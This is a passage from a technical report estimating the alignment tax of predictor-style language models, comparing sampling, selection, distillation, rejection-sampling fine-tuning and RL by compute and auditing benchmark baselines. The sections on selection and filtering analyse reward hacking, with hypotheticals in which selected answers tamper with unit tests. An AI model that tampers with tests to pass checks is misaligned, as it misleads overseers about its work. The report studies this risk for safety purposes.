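where β(a | x) is how often the recorded attempts took action a in situation x, and f is the probability density of the return R. The model takes an action more often if that action more often preceded the requested return.

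Sampling and selection can match the best that RL could achieve for a language model with a pass-or-fail reward. A model that perfectly predicts text, given that the final answer is correct, would always answer correctly. The formula gives the conditions for this.

Outcomes must depend on the actions rather than on luck. Suppose a gamble pays 10 points 10% of the time and nothing otherwise, a safe action always pays 5, and half the recorded attempts took each action. Because only the gamble ever led to 10 points, a model asked for a return of 10 always gambles and earns 1 point on average, whereas RL would learn to take the safe action. The condition usually holds when a program checks a model's solution, but it fails when success depends on a user's mood or an unreliable website.

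The record must also contain the requested return. If no recorded attempt solved a maze, a model conditioned on success has no example of what precedes it. RL that makes new attempts might still succeed by combining the good first half of one attempt with the good second half of another. Even when the record does contain successes, the model may have to predict well from very few of them.

The benchmark results for these methods date mainly from 2021 and 2022 and cover Atari games and simulated robots. They showed that the approach could compete with the offline RL algorithms of that time, which is weak evidence about RL on current language models. With a pass-or-fail reward, the approach also resembles fine-tuning on successful samples, and neither adds to the compute needed for each answer after training.

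### The tax on each query

The table shows how much of RL's gain a fixed base model recovered. Its unit of inference compute is the amount the base model uses for one ordinary answer. The scores in the first two rows come from Karan and Du, and the rest come from Zhang and colleagues. The estimates of power sampling's inference compute were calculated for this report, as were all the recovered shares except the 35%.

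| Method without RL | Model and test | Inference per query | Share of RL's gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 1 | 54% |
| Power sampling | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | about 12 | 86% |
| Power sampling | Qwen3-4B, AIME | about 20 | none beyond greedy decoding |
| Forced first word | Qwen3-4B, AIME | 1, possibly longer | 35% |
| 4 samples and a perfect checker | Qwen3-4B, AIME | 4 | about 100% |
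| 16 samples and a perfect checker | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 16 | 89% |

The figure of four samples is an interpolation. The base model solved 10% of the AIME problems with one sample and 30% with sixteen. If pass@k rises linearly with log k, it reaches the RL-trained model's 19.3% at about k = 4. The same calculation with Yue and colleagues' results on Omni-MATH also gives about four. The RL-trained model's answers to AIME problems were twice as long as the base model's, so four base-model answers take only twice as many tokens as one RL-trained answer. The tax would then be about 100%, the same as for always running best-of-2 in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

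On the easier MATH-500, more samples helped surprisingly little. Even with sixteen samples and a perfect checker, the base model solved only 82.9% of problems, fewer than the RL-trained model solved with one sample. A tax measured on one test can therefore be badly wrong for another, even with the same pair of models.

Sampling adds the same amount of compute to every query, while an RL run uses its compute once. RL therefore takes less compute overall once the number of queries exceeds the compute of the RL run divided by the extra inference compute per query. Yue and colleagues used 128 problems and eight attempts per problem in each training step, or 153,600 attempts over 150 steps. An attempt in training takes about four times as much compute as an answer of the same length in use, if we apply the operation counts from the chess study and leave out the reference model. The run therefore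 takes as much compute as about 614,000 answers.

| Extra answers per query | Queries before 150 RL steps are cheaper | Queries before 450 RL steps are cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (four samples) | 205,000 | 614,000 |
| 11 (power sampling) | 56,000 | 168,000 |
| 31 (32 samples) | 20,000 | 59,000 |
| 255 (256 samples) | 2,400 | 7,200 |

These figures are based on the assumption that answers have the same length before and after RL, and they exclude the trial runs needed to choose good settings. Both simplifications favour RL, but a commercial service would still soon handle more queries than this.

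Model developers' large RL runs take more queries to save compute overall. Epoch AI's two estimates for DeepSeek imply that R1's additional training took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, so an answer of 9,000 tokens takes roughly 6.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If sampling required eleven extra answers per query, RL would use less total compute after about 80 million queries. But Karan and Du's sampler uses more compute relative to a single answer as answers get longer. With the same block size, it would generate about 120 times as many tokens as a single answer, and RL would use less total compute after about 7.5 million queries. A service with ten million queries a day would reach the first total in eight days and the second within a day.

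Sampling is therefore reasonable for a small number of valuable queries, such as research problems with a reliable checker, but expensive for a popular product. These calculations don't apply to tasks like the mazes, where the base model failed every attempt. The extra compute that sampling would need on such tasks has no measured upper limit, and solving them would require a better base model or some other kind of training.

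### Selection as a form of optimisation

People who prefer predictors want to avoid systems that pursue reward, but selecting a predictor's answers by their score can bring the same problem back in the answers that users see. RL with a KL penalty aims for a distribution proportional to p(x) · exp(r(x)/β), where p is the base model's distribution, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Talwar and colleagues show that a reward of β(α − 1) · log p(x) turns this into p(x)^α, the power distribution. A sampler for the power distribution therefore has the same target as RL that rewards a model for writing text to which the base model gives high probability.

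Selecting answers with an external scorer can also favour answers that exploit the scorer's mistakes. Suppose one answer in a thousand tampers with the unit tests and gets a higher score than any honest solution. Best-of-32 would select such an answer about 3% of the time, best-of-1,000 about 63% and best-of-4,000 about 98%. The developer would see the same behaviour from a model that RL had taught to tamper with the tests.

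However, selecting the best of n complete answers can make any particular answer at most n times as likely as it was under the base model. An attack on the scorer that the model would write once in a billion attempts remains very rare under best-of-32. RL has no such limit because each update starts from the result of the previous one.

Selecting partial answers weakens this protection. In the method that keeps four of sixteen partial answers every 64 tokens, each round can make a given text up to four times as likely. An answer of about 1,560 tokens goes through 24 rounds, so its likelihood could rise by a factor of up to 4²⁴, or nearly 300 trillion. The actual increase will usually be much smaller, but a developer could no longer rely on a small n to keep the answers close to what the base model would write.

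Unlike RL, selection leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a successful attack on the scorer does not become more likely in later samples. Training never rewards the model for working out what the scorer favours, which was the main worry about hidden goals. The safety of the result still depends on the base model. *Scalable Power Sampling* warns that sharpening could strengthen hazardous knowledge or biases as effectively as it strengthens mathematical reasoning. Very demanding selection may also favour text that the predictor attributes to a capable AI, which Hubinger and colleagues wanted to avoid. They also expected training on the selected answers to have much the same effect as RL.

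## Predictive models trained by imitation

Sampling and selection add compute to every answer, while imitation, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on good examples, does not. With SFT, the alignment tax depends heavily on whether the examples come from people, a larger model trained with RL, or the model itself.

### RL and SFT from the same checkpoints

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, compared RL with SFT from the same starting points. They pretrained a model with one billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, 20% of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint, they ran RL alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL, all on the same mathematics questions. Ordinary SFT used one worked solution per question, while a version called SFT-Gold used every available solution, about 23 per question. RL used no solutions and rewarded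 the model mainly for correct final answers. Every run continued until the scores stopped improving.

On GSM8K, RL raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18% in a model pretrained on only 4 billion tokens. From 10 billion tokens on, RL had higher pass@1 than SFT and did about as well as SFT followed by RL. SFT-Gold, which used more demonstrations, roughly matched RL on pass@1 and beat it on pass@8 and pass@32. SFT-Gold followed by RL had the highest pass@1.

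The last result matters most for the tax, because SFT-Gold is the best baseline here. RL still improved on it with one answer per question, but a developer who can check 32 samples would do better with SFT-Gold alone.

On MATH, which is harder, RL improved on the base checkpoints by 5 to 10 percentage points but never caught up with either kind of SFT, according to the project page for *RL Excursions during Pretraining* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026). Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining closed that gap. Increasing the model to four billion parameters took about four times the pretraining compute and raised its scores, but did not increase the gain from RL. How much RL adds can therefore depend more on the content of the pretraining text than on the amount of pretraining compute.

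RL from the earliest checkpoints was also unreliable. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens of pretraining, some random seeds gave large gains on GSM8K and others almost none. The project page reports only the best of four seeds, so the jump from 2% to 18% reflects the best run rather than a typical one.

### The compute behind the comparison

This design could show how many more pretraining tokens SFT needs to match RL. One would find the score RL reaches from an early checkpoint, find the later checkpoint from which SFT reaches the same score, and divide its token count by that of the early checkpoint. Bansal and colleagues report no such ratio. They also compare the methods at the same checkpoint rather than at equal compute, although the methods use very different amounts of compute.

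The table gives a new estimate based on their settings. It assumes that all of the roughly 80,000 GSM8K-style questions were used, that answers are equally long under every method, and that RL takes 10 operations per parameter per token and SFT takes 6, as in the chess study.

| Method | Answers processed | Compute relative to SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 1 solution per question, 5 passes | 0.4 million | 1 |
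| SFT-Gold, 23 solutions per question, 5 passes | 9.2 million | 23 |
| RL, 32 attempts per question, 10 passes | 25.6 million | 107 |

If an answer has about 200 tokens, the RL run takes as much compute as pretraining on another 8.5 billion tokens. That is about twice the pretraining of the checkpoint that had seen 4 billion tokens. A fair comparison at equal compute would therefore be between RL from that checkpoint and SFT from a checkpoint that had seen about 12 billion tokens. RL could probably have used less compute, since Bansal and colleagues found that five attempts per question led to about the same final score as 64.

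The table leaves out the compute used to produce the demonstrations. Language models wrote the solutions in OpenMathInstruct, the dataset used here, so SFT-Gold benefits from the training of those models, which the table also omits.

### Distillation from a teacher trained with RL

Distillation makes this dependence explicit and has produced some of the best results for imitation. DeepSeek fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on outputs from its own reasoning models and separately ran more than 10,000 steps of RL on the same base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the distilled model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 and the RL-trained model scored 47.0%.

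The training set had about 805,000 examples. Around 600,000 were reasoning examples, for which DeepSeek sampled several answers per question from a model that had been through a first stage of RL and kept only the correct ones. The student never received a reward, but it imitated reasoning that RL had shaped, and DeepSeek had used a reward to select most of the examples.

In the DeepSeek experiment, the student learned from finished answers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores every token of it. The score is

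log p_teacher(token) − log p_student(token)

so a token to which the teacher gives 60% and the student 30% scores about +0.7, and one to which the teacher gives 1% and the student 30% scores about −3.4. The student thus gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes, which a collection of good answers may never contain. As in pretraining, the feedback covers every token, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as the reason for the method's efficiency.

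The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation with RL from the same checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model. Distillation reached 74.4% on AIME 2024 in 1,800 GPU-hours, while RL reached 67.6% in 17,920. The checkpoint had already been trained on a teacher's answers, so the RL run also benefited from distillation. The Qwen team also found that distillation improved pass@64 in its small models.

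On-policy distillation can also use less compute than SFT on a teacher's answers. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises an experiment in which SFT on answers to 400,000 prompts brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 60% on AIME 2024. The experimenters estimated that SFT would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. Starting from the 400,000-prompt model, on-policy distillation reached 70% in about 150 steps. This took about a ninth of the compute estimated for SFT if the teacher's answers already existed, and as little as a thirtieth if they had to be generated. Both figures depend on extrapolating a straight line well beyond the data.

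Distillation saves compute over RL because it needs fewer updates. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) reports that GRPO and on-policy distillation need the same number of passes through a network per update, but distillation needs slightly more computation because its teacher is larger than the student. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), distillation runs took about 16 hours on one GPU and RL runs took about 14.

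The method can also fail. In self-distillation, the teacher is the student itself with extra information, such as a reference solution, in its prompt, which might suit a developer who doesn't want an RL-trained teacher. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) found that adding one form of self-distillation to GRPO lowered the average score on agent tasks from 49.7 to 43.1 and raised training time from 837 to 996 GPU-hours. The experiment doesn't show how well self-distillation works without RL.

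### Counting the teacher's compute

A student's training run can seem to take little compute because the RL was done on its teacher. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), distillation raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 10% to above 41% on AIME 2024 within 150 updates, while GRPO on the same student reached 35% after 240. The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through 105 updates of GRPO. If the compute of an update is proportional to model size, those 105 updates took as much compute as about 490 updates of the student, which brings the total for distillation to about 640 student-sized updates, compared with 240 for GRPO.

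The same correction is larger for DeepSeek. Training a 32-billion-parameter student for one pass over DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens of examples takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimates imply that turning DeepSeek-V3 into R1 took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 700 times as much.

How much of the teacher's compute to include depends on whose compute is being counted and for what purpose. If the teacher's extra training takes T, each student's takes s, and n students share the teacher, the total per student is s + T/n. If RL directly on the student would take r, distillation needs less compute once n exceeds T/(r − s).

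The next table applies this to both comparisons. For Qwen, we assume that the teacher has 32 billion parameters and that its RL took four times as many GPU-hours as RL on the 8-billion-parameter student. For DeepSeek, we assume that RL on the student used 512 attempts per step, as in R1-Zero's training, averaging 5,000 tokens each, which puts the compute for that RL at about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

| How the teacher's extra training counts | Qwen, compute relative to RL on the student | DeepSeek, compute relative to RL on the student |
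|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| In full, for one student | 4.1 | 73 |
| Shared among 10 students | 0.50 | 7.4 |
| Shared among 100 students | 0.14 | 0.83 |

A value of 0.10 means a tax of −90%, and 4.1 means a tax of 310%. The break-even point is five students for Qwen and about 81 for DeepSeek. All the figures somewhat understate distillation's efficiency because the distilled models also scored higher, but they also overstate it by leaving out the compute for writing the examples and pretraining the teacher. If DeepSeek had pretrained V3 only to teach one 32-billion-parameter student, the ratio would rise from 73 to almost 500.

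Excluding the teacher's compute is reasonable for a company that already has a reasoning model and wants a smaller one. As with Orca, though, distillation can't improve a company's best model or help a developer who wants to avoid RL entirely. A teacher can also be trained on another model's answers. The Qwen team prepared its flagship models for RL by fine-tuning them on answers from QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model that it had also trained with RL.

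### Training on a model's own correct answers

A developer without a teacher model can fine-tune the base model on its own correct attempts. This is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). Repeating it with the improved model, as in STaR, is often called expert iteration.

GRPO also trains on the wrong attempts. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If four of sixteen attempts are correct, each correct one gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. RFT trains only on the four correct attempts and discards the other twelve, so it never directly makes a wrong answer less likely.

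In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) tested how much this difference matters on artificial counting problems, such as taking a range of numbers, keeping the multiples of 3, doubling them and giving the median. Training changed only a small adapter on Qwen3-4B-Base. GRPO and RFT each had 19,200 attempts at the same 100 problems. RFT took all its attempts from the base model at the start, while GRPO generated new ones at each of its 300 steps. To avoid a weak baseline, Chaudhry tried nine settings for each RFT arm, but used only one published recipe for GRPO.

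| Training | Accuracy, easy problems in training | Accuracy, mixed problems in training |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3% | 67.3% |
| RFT | 65.9% | 69.6% |
| GRPO | 74.3% | 78.8% |

GRPO beat RFT by 8.4 points after training on easy problems and by 9.2 after training on mixed ones. Both methods had the same number of attempts but used different amounts of compute, because RFT trains on its correct answers several times and GRPO uses each attempt once. By a rough count of operations from Chaudhry's token totals, RFT used about three times as much compute as GRPO on the easy problems and still scored lower. On the mixed problems, GRPO used perhaps 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as RFT. Extra compute therefore can't explain GRPO's lead in both cases.

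RFT trained the model mostly on problems it could already solve. Only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers RFT kept from the mixed set came from hard problems. On hard test problems, RFT did no better than the base model's 29%, while GRPO reached 58%. Limiting the number of answers kept per problem might help RFT, but Chaudhry did not test this.

On a third training set, which had only problems that the base model solved sometimes but not always, GRPO led by 10.9 points. Three rounds of RFT, each starting from the latest model, closed 3.2 points of that gap, or about 30%. The rest could come from learning from failures, from more frequent sampling, or from GRPO's higher learning rate and larger number of attempts on that set. The 3.2-point gain is also not much larger than the 2.3-point change that Chaudhry saw when testing the same model on another machine.

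Other studies found almost no gap. Chaudhry reports that Xiong and colleagues (2025) found training only on correct answers competitive with GRPO, and that Samineni and colleagues (2025) argued that GRPO amounts to repeated filtered SFT. In both cases, the filtered method sampled its answers from the current model at every iteration. Much of what RL achieves therefore seems to come from repeatedly sampling from the improving model, though Chaudhry ran only three rounds, too few to confirm this.

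As in Yue and colleagues' experiments, none of Chaudhry's methods increased the number of problems the model could solve. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 98% of a hundred test problems and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

### When filtering becomes optimisation

The methods that come closest to GRPO are also the hardest to call prediction. If r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the gradient of the expected reward is the average of

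r(x) · ∇ log p(x)

over answers x that the model writes itself. SFT on the model's own correct answers follows the same direction in its first update. The loss function therefore can't tell us whether a system is a predictor. The source of the examples and the number of rounds are more informative.

Suppose first that a program removes the wrong solutions from a collection written by people, and a model is trained on the rest. This is prediction by any reasonable definition, because the model learns to predict people who got the answer right, and its own behaviour doesn't affect what it learns.

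In one round of RFT, the model writes the examples, and the reward affects which of its habits training strengthens. This effect is limited, because if half of all attempts pass the check, filtering can at most double the share of any kind of answer. A model that fits the filtered answers perfectly would predict what the base model writes when it passes the check, which is close to the conditioning that Hubinger and colleagues describe.

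Repeated rounds have no such limit. Suppose a model at first tampers with the tests in 1% of its attempts at programming problems, and these attempts always pass. Each round uses new problems, of which honest attempts solve half. The odds of tampering then double every round.

| Rounds of filtering | Share of attempts that tamper |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 7 | 56% |
| 10 | 91% |

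The model has only been trained to predict the next token, but its weights have still changed in the direction that earned the most reward. The second round is a sensible place to draw the line between a predictor and a reward-optimising agent, because from then on the examples are written by a model that training on high-reward examples has already changed. A stricter reader, following Hubinger and colleagues, could draw the line at the first round, because those examples were also selected by reward.

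On-policy distillation is hard to classify for a different reason. It is a kind of RL, because it updates the student's weights to raise a score on tokens the student generates. But a perfect copy of the teacher would get the highest score, so the student is not rewarded for finding behaviour the teacher would not produce. A perfect copy of a teacher that only predicts people also only predicts people, while a student trained on a reward-optimising agent learns to act like one.

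### Generalisation after SFT and after RL

A tax measured on the training task is too low if imitation damages other abilities. Bansal and colleagues cite *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025), whose title states the usual view, and they found some support for it. On six general benchmarks outside mathematics, both kinds of SFT lowered the average score by 4 to 8 percentage points, while RL left it almost unchanged.

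Some of this damage may come from the training settings. Bansal and colleagues used a learning rate 40 times higher for SFT than for RL, and larger steps can overwrite more of what a model learned in pretraining. They also fine-tuned only on mathematics, whereas a developer could mix general text into the examples. When they averaged an RL update and an SFT update at every step, the model kept its general abilities, but a developer who rejects RL cannot use this method.

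Training a model on good answers can harm it, even when the model wrote them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports that SFT on Qwen3-32B's own samples made the model worse. At first, such samples match the model's outputs on average. Once random errors in training have moved the weights, the fixed samples no longer match what the model would write. RL and on-policy distillation avoid this problem by generating new samples during training.

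According to a later challenge, RL generalises better because of the data it learns from. As Chaudhry describes it, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe that GRPO learns only from problems where some attempts succeed and others fail. In their experiments on images, SFT on examples selected for difficulty could surpass GRPO on unfamiliar tests. Chaudhry tried a similar selection for RFT on counting problems and expected it to recover most of GRPO's lead, but accuracy fell by 2.7 points, which is close to the noise. An important difference is that Lu and colleagues trained on correct labels, while Chaudhry trained on the model's own reasoning.

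Chaudhry also tested the models on longer counting problems than any in training. GRPO scored 3 to 8 points higher than RFT, but between 20% and 55% of its answers hit the length limit and counted as wrong, so the true difference is unclear. These results suggest that a developer who relies on imitation should measure its side effects and may need extra data or training to undo them, but they do not support a general rule about SFT and RL.

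### Predictors without any help from RL

Nobody appears to have published the alignment tax of a frontier-scale predictor built without data from RL-trained models. The comparison by Bansal and colleagues is the closest in design, but it uses models with one and four billion parameters and leaves larger ones to future work. InstructGPT is still the closest in kind, but its 130-fold figure for RL over SFT on human demonstrations is of little use for estimating the effect on mathematics or programming today.

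DeepSeek's models allow a rough comparison at a larger scale. R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 started from the same base model, and R1-Zero was then trained only with RL. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 39.2% for V3, but only 46.6% on following instructions, compared with 86.1% for V3. V3's later training also included RL and some distillation from R1, so a predictor trained only on human examples might have scored lower on AIME.

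A proper test would need long worked solutions produced without RL. The reasoning part of DeepSeek's training set contains about 4 billion tokens. If a person can write 1,000 tokens of careful reasoning in an hour, people would need about 2,000 working years to write that much. A developer could use far fewer examples, or filter a base model's own attempts once, but nobody has measured the results of either approach at this scale. The tax might then be mostly human labour, which a multiple of pretraining compute does not measure.

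The pretraining text would need the same care. The web now contains many answers written by RL-trained models, and a base model that learns from them has imitated such models before anyone fine-tunes it. Removing those answers would probably make the predictor weaker and the measured tax higher, but leaving them in would give the predictor some of the benefit of RL that the developer meant to avoid.

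## Errors from unequal tuning and unlike benchmarks

Converting scores into a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) magnifies any errors in them. Suppose scores on a benchmark rise by 10 points with every tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and a researcher tests a family of base models with a prompt that lowers each model's score by 5 points. The RL-trained model was trained with this prompt, so its score is unaffected. The pretraining curve is then 5 points too low, which inflates the CEG by a factor of 10^(5/10), or about 3.2. On a benchmark where scores rise by 30 points with every tenfold increase, the same mistake inflates the CEG by a factor of only 10^(5/30), or about 1.5.

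Even when scores are correct, the CEG for a given gain depends just as much on the benchmark. A gain of 10 points gives a CEG of 10 on the first benchmark and 2.2 on the second. Two published CEGs may therefore differ partly because they come from different benchmarks, as probably happened with Minerva.

| Error in the score difference | Error in the CEG at 10 points per tenfold increase | Error in the CEG at 30 points per tenfold increase |
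|---|---|---|
| 3.3 points (one problem on a 30-problem test) | 2.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 5 points | 3.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 points | 10 times | 2.2 times |
| 15 points | 32 times | 3.2 times |

Poor testing of base models usually makes RL look better, but it can also make RL look worse. This can happen when an error lowers the scores of small base models more than those of large ones, which makes the fitted line steeper. Suppose three base models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, should score 20%, 30% and 40%, but the two smaller ones often fail to follow the answer format and score 10% and 25%. The fitted slope rises from 10 to 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the CEG of a 15-point gain from RL falls from 32 to 10. An error that lowers every score equally, including the RL-trained model's, doesn't change the CEG if the fitted line is straight.

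### Baselines that were too low

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the pre-RL scores reported in seven widely shared papers on RL for reasoning with scores from the models' developers or from independent re-evaluations. In most of the papers, the pre-RL score was much too low. In several cases, the model scored worse after RL than the original model did in a standard evaluation.

They suspected simple causes, such as the wrong prompt format, a program that failed to recognise correct answers, an unsuitable temperature or too low a limit on answer length. A developer can fix all of these without changing the model's weights, so the resulting improvement belongs in the baseline. In Karan and Du's experiments, lowering the temperature alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH500 by 13 points.

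One of the seven papers was *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). Its main experiment applied RL to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, and correct rewards raised the MATH500 score by 29.1 points from about 49%. However, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured 64.3% for the same base model. The table shows how much this difference in starting score affects the CEG. The two slopes are only illustrative.

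| Baseline | Gain from RL | CEG at 10 points per tenfold increase | CEG at 30 points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 49% | 29.1 points | 810 | 9.3 |
| 64.3% | 13.8 points | 24 | 2.9 |

The second row is correct only if a better evaluation would leave the RL-trained model's score at about 78%. Chandak and colleagues could not test this because they compared published numbers instead of running the trained models themselves. If better settings also raised the score after RL, the true gain would be larger than 13.8 points. Their audit therefore shows that the papers provided too little evidence for their claims, but it does not show that RL had no effect.

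Hochlehnert and colleagues compared base and RL-trained models more fairly, by testing both with the same software and choosing the best sampling settings for each. Three RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH500, 12 to 15 points above the base model. These versions used other RL recipes, but the result suggests that about half of the 29-point gain was real.

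Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Reasoning or Memorization?* and reached a less favourable estimate. The official chat template, a set of markers that developers put around a conversation, greatly lowered the base model's score. Without the template, and with greedy decoding, the base model scored about as well as the RL-trained model did at the end. By that comparison, the gain is close to zero and the CEG is close to 1. With a gain of 12 to 15 points and the shallower slope, the CEG would be about 17 to 32. The estimates differ entirely because of how researchers prompt and sample from the base model.

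### Noise on small tests

Scores also vary when the model and prompt stay the same. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 random seeds each, and pass@1 varied by 5 to 15 percentage points on the small tests. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. The same model's scores, averaged over several seeds, still differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters.

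They recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests of this size because scores vary between runs. In their results on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 20.7% and Oat-Zero, an RL-trained version of it, averaged 28.0%, with standard deviations between runs of 3.8 and 3.1 points. The table converts this 7.3-point gain into an equivalent increase in compute, assuming that each tenfold increase adds 10 points.

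| Runs per model | 95% interval for the gain | 95% interval for the CEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.3 to 16.9 points | 0.6 to 49 |
| 10 | 4.3 to 10.3 points | 2.7 to 11 |

With a single run of each model, the data would be consistent both with RL making the model worse and with RL helping as much as almost fifty times the pretraining compute.

Even the narrower interval covers only the randomness of sampling answers to those thirty problems. On AIME 2025, a newer test of the same kind, Oat-Zero scored 8.8% and the base model 8.7%. Another RL-trained version, LIMR, was 10 points ahead of the base model on the 2024 test but slightly behind it on the 2025 test. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret such differences as overfitting to older benchmarks. Scores on the newer test may also rise more slowly with pretraining compute at this level, so that even a small gain is equivalent to a lot of compute.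 RL can still help on new problems. Open Reasoner Zero, trained from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, raised the score on AIME 2025 from 0% to 15.7%.

In the same re-evaluation, most RL on a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 brought no significant gain. The developers of Open-RS had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points, which Hochlehnert and colleagues could not reproduce. DeepScaleR was the exception, gaining about 8 points on each AIME test. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that SFT on reasoning traces generalises better than RL. But several of the best SFT models were trained on traces generated by DeepSeek-R1, so their results also depend on the RL compute used to train that model.

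### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers at random, and its MATH500 score still rose by 21.4 points, almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Random rewards often had no effect on Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

Their explanation is that GRPO reinforces what the model already tends to do. The algorithm clips its updates, which limits how far one step can change a token's probability, and this limit affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in computer code that it cannot run, and it does well on problems where it uses this method. Under spurious rewards, the share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90%. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler choice between two actions with equal average rewards. GRPO shifted probability towards the action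 that was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, did not.

A second explanation is that the test problems had leaked into the pretraining text. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and had them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. Qwen also completed 20% of the AIME 2024 problems this way but none from AIME 2025, which fits the finding that RL gains on the 2024 test disappeared on the 2025 one. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, training with correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards quickly made it worse.

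*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the role of contamination because the datasets it used for RL do not appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed training sources. This is only a partial answer, because Wu and colleagues' evidence concerns the test problems. In a review of the debate, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a third explanation, that strong models gain from random rewards because they make fewer mistakes for those rewards to reinforce. It leaves the question open because the studies differ in prompts, models and clipping. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly proposes that surprising RL results depend on how well the model can already do the task, as measured by pass@k.

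More recent experiments make it unlikely that leaked test problems explain all the gains from random rewards. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, saw such gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of ordinary pretraining on 3.9 trillion tokens and one after only 5 billion more tokens from a curated mixture. They trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. With one set of answers, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. With another set, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6.

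The best run can be misleading, as the same experiment shows. Where the average gain was 4.5 points, the best of sixteen runs took the later checkpoint from 13.5% to 80.0%, a gain about fifteen times the average. Many of the highest figures from Mao and colleagues also come from the best of several runs, including one from training on questions made of random tokens. When the prompt still asked the model to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs on these questions raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%, but without that instruction accuracy never rose above 23%.

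A large gain can occur even when the reward carries no information about correct answers, and for the CEG this matters more than which explanation is right. A control run with random rewards can show how much of an improvement depends on checking answers. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, correct rewards raised the score by 7.7 points more than random rewards did. If each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 10 points, that difference gives a CEG of about 6, while the full gain of 29.1 points gives about 810. The subtraction is rough, because correct rewards would produce some of the same changes as random ones. But a predictor might get much of the gain from random rewards through a better prompt or a few examples of the right format, and that part would not belong to the alignment tax.

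Starting scores can't replace such controls. Mao and colleagues also found two checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems before RL. After RL with the same correct rewards, one reached at most 8.5% and the other 55%. Leaked problems can also distort the pretraining curve. If larger base models memorise more of the test, the curve steepens, which lowers the CEG. But a prompt that keeps base models from recalling the answers raises the CEG. The net effect of contamination on a CEG is therefore uncertain without tests on fresh problems.

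### Unequal tuning

Researchers have measured the effect of unequal tuning much more carefully for optimizers than for RL. An optimizer is the rule for turning the gradient of the loss into changes in the weights. Most developers use AdamW, but researchers have claimed that newer optimizers reach the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and searched thoroughly for good settings for each optimizer.

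Their measure of speed works like the CEG, with training data in place of compute. For each model size N, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss as a function of the number of tokens D:

L(D) = α · D^(−B) + β

If a new optimizer reached some loss with D_new tokens, they used the curve to find the number of tokens, D_AdamW, that AdamW would need to reach the same loss. The speed-up is D_AdamW/D_new.

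Wen and colleagues began their search near the published settings for each optimizer. They changed one setting at a time, tried a grid of values for it, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until nothing improved. For larger models, they searched only the settings whose best values changed with scale, and for the largest they predicted those values from a fitted formula.

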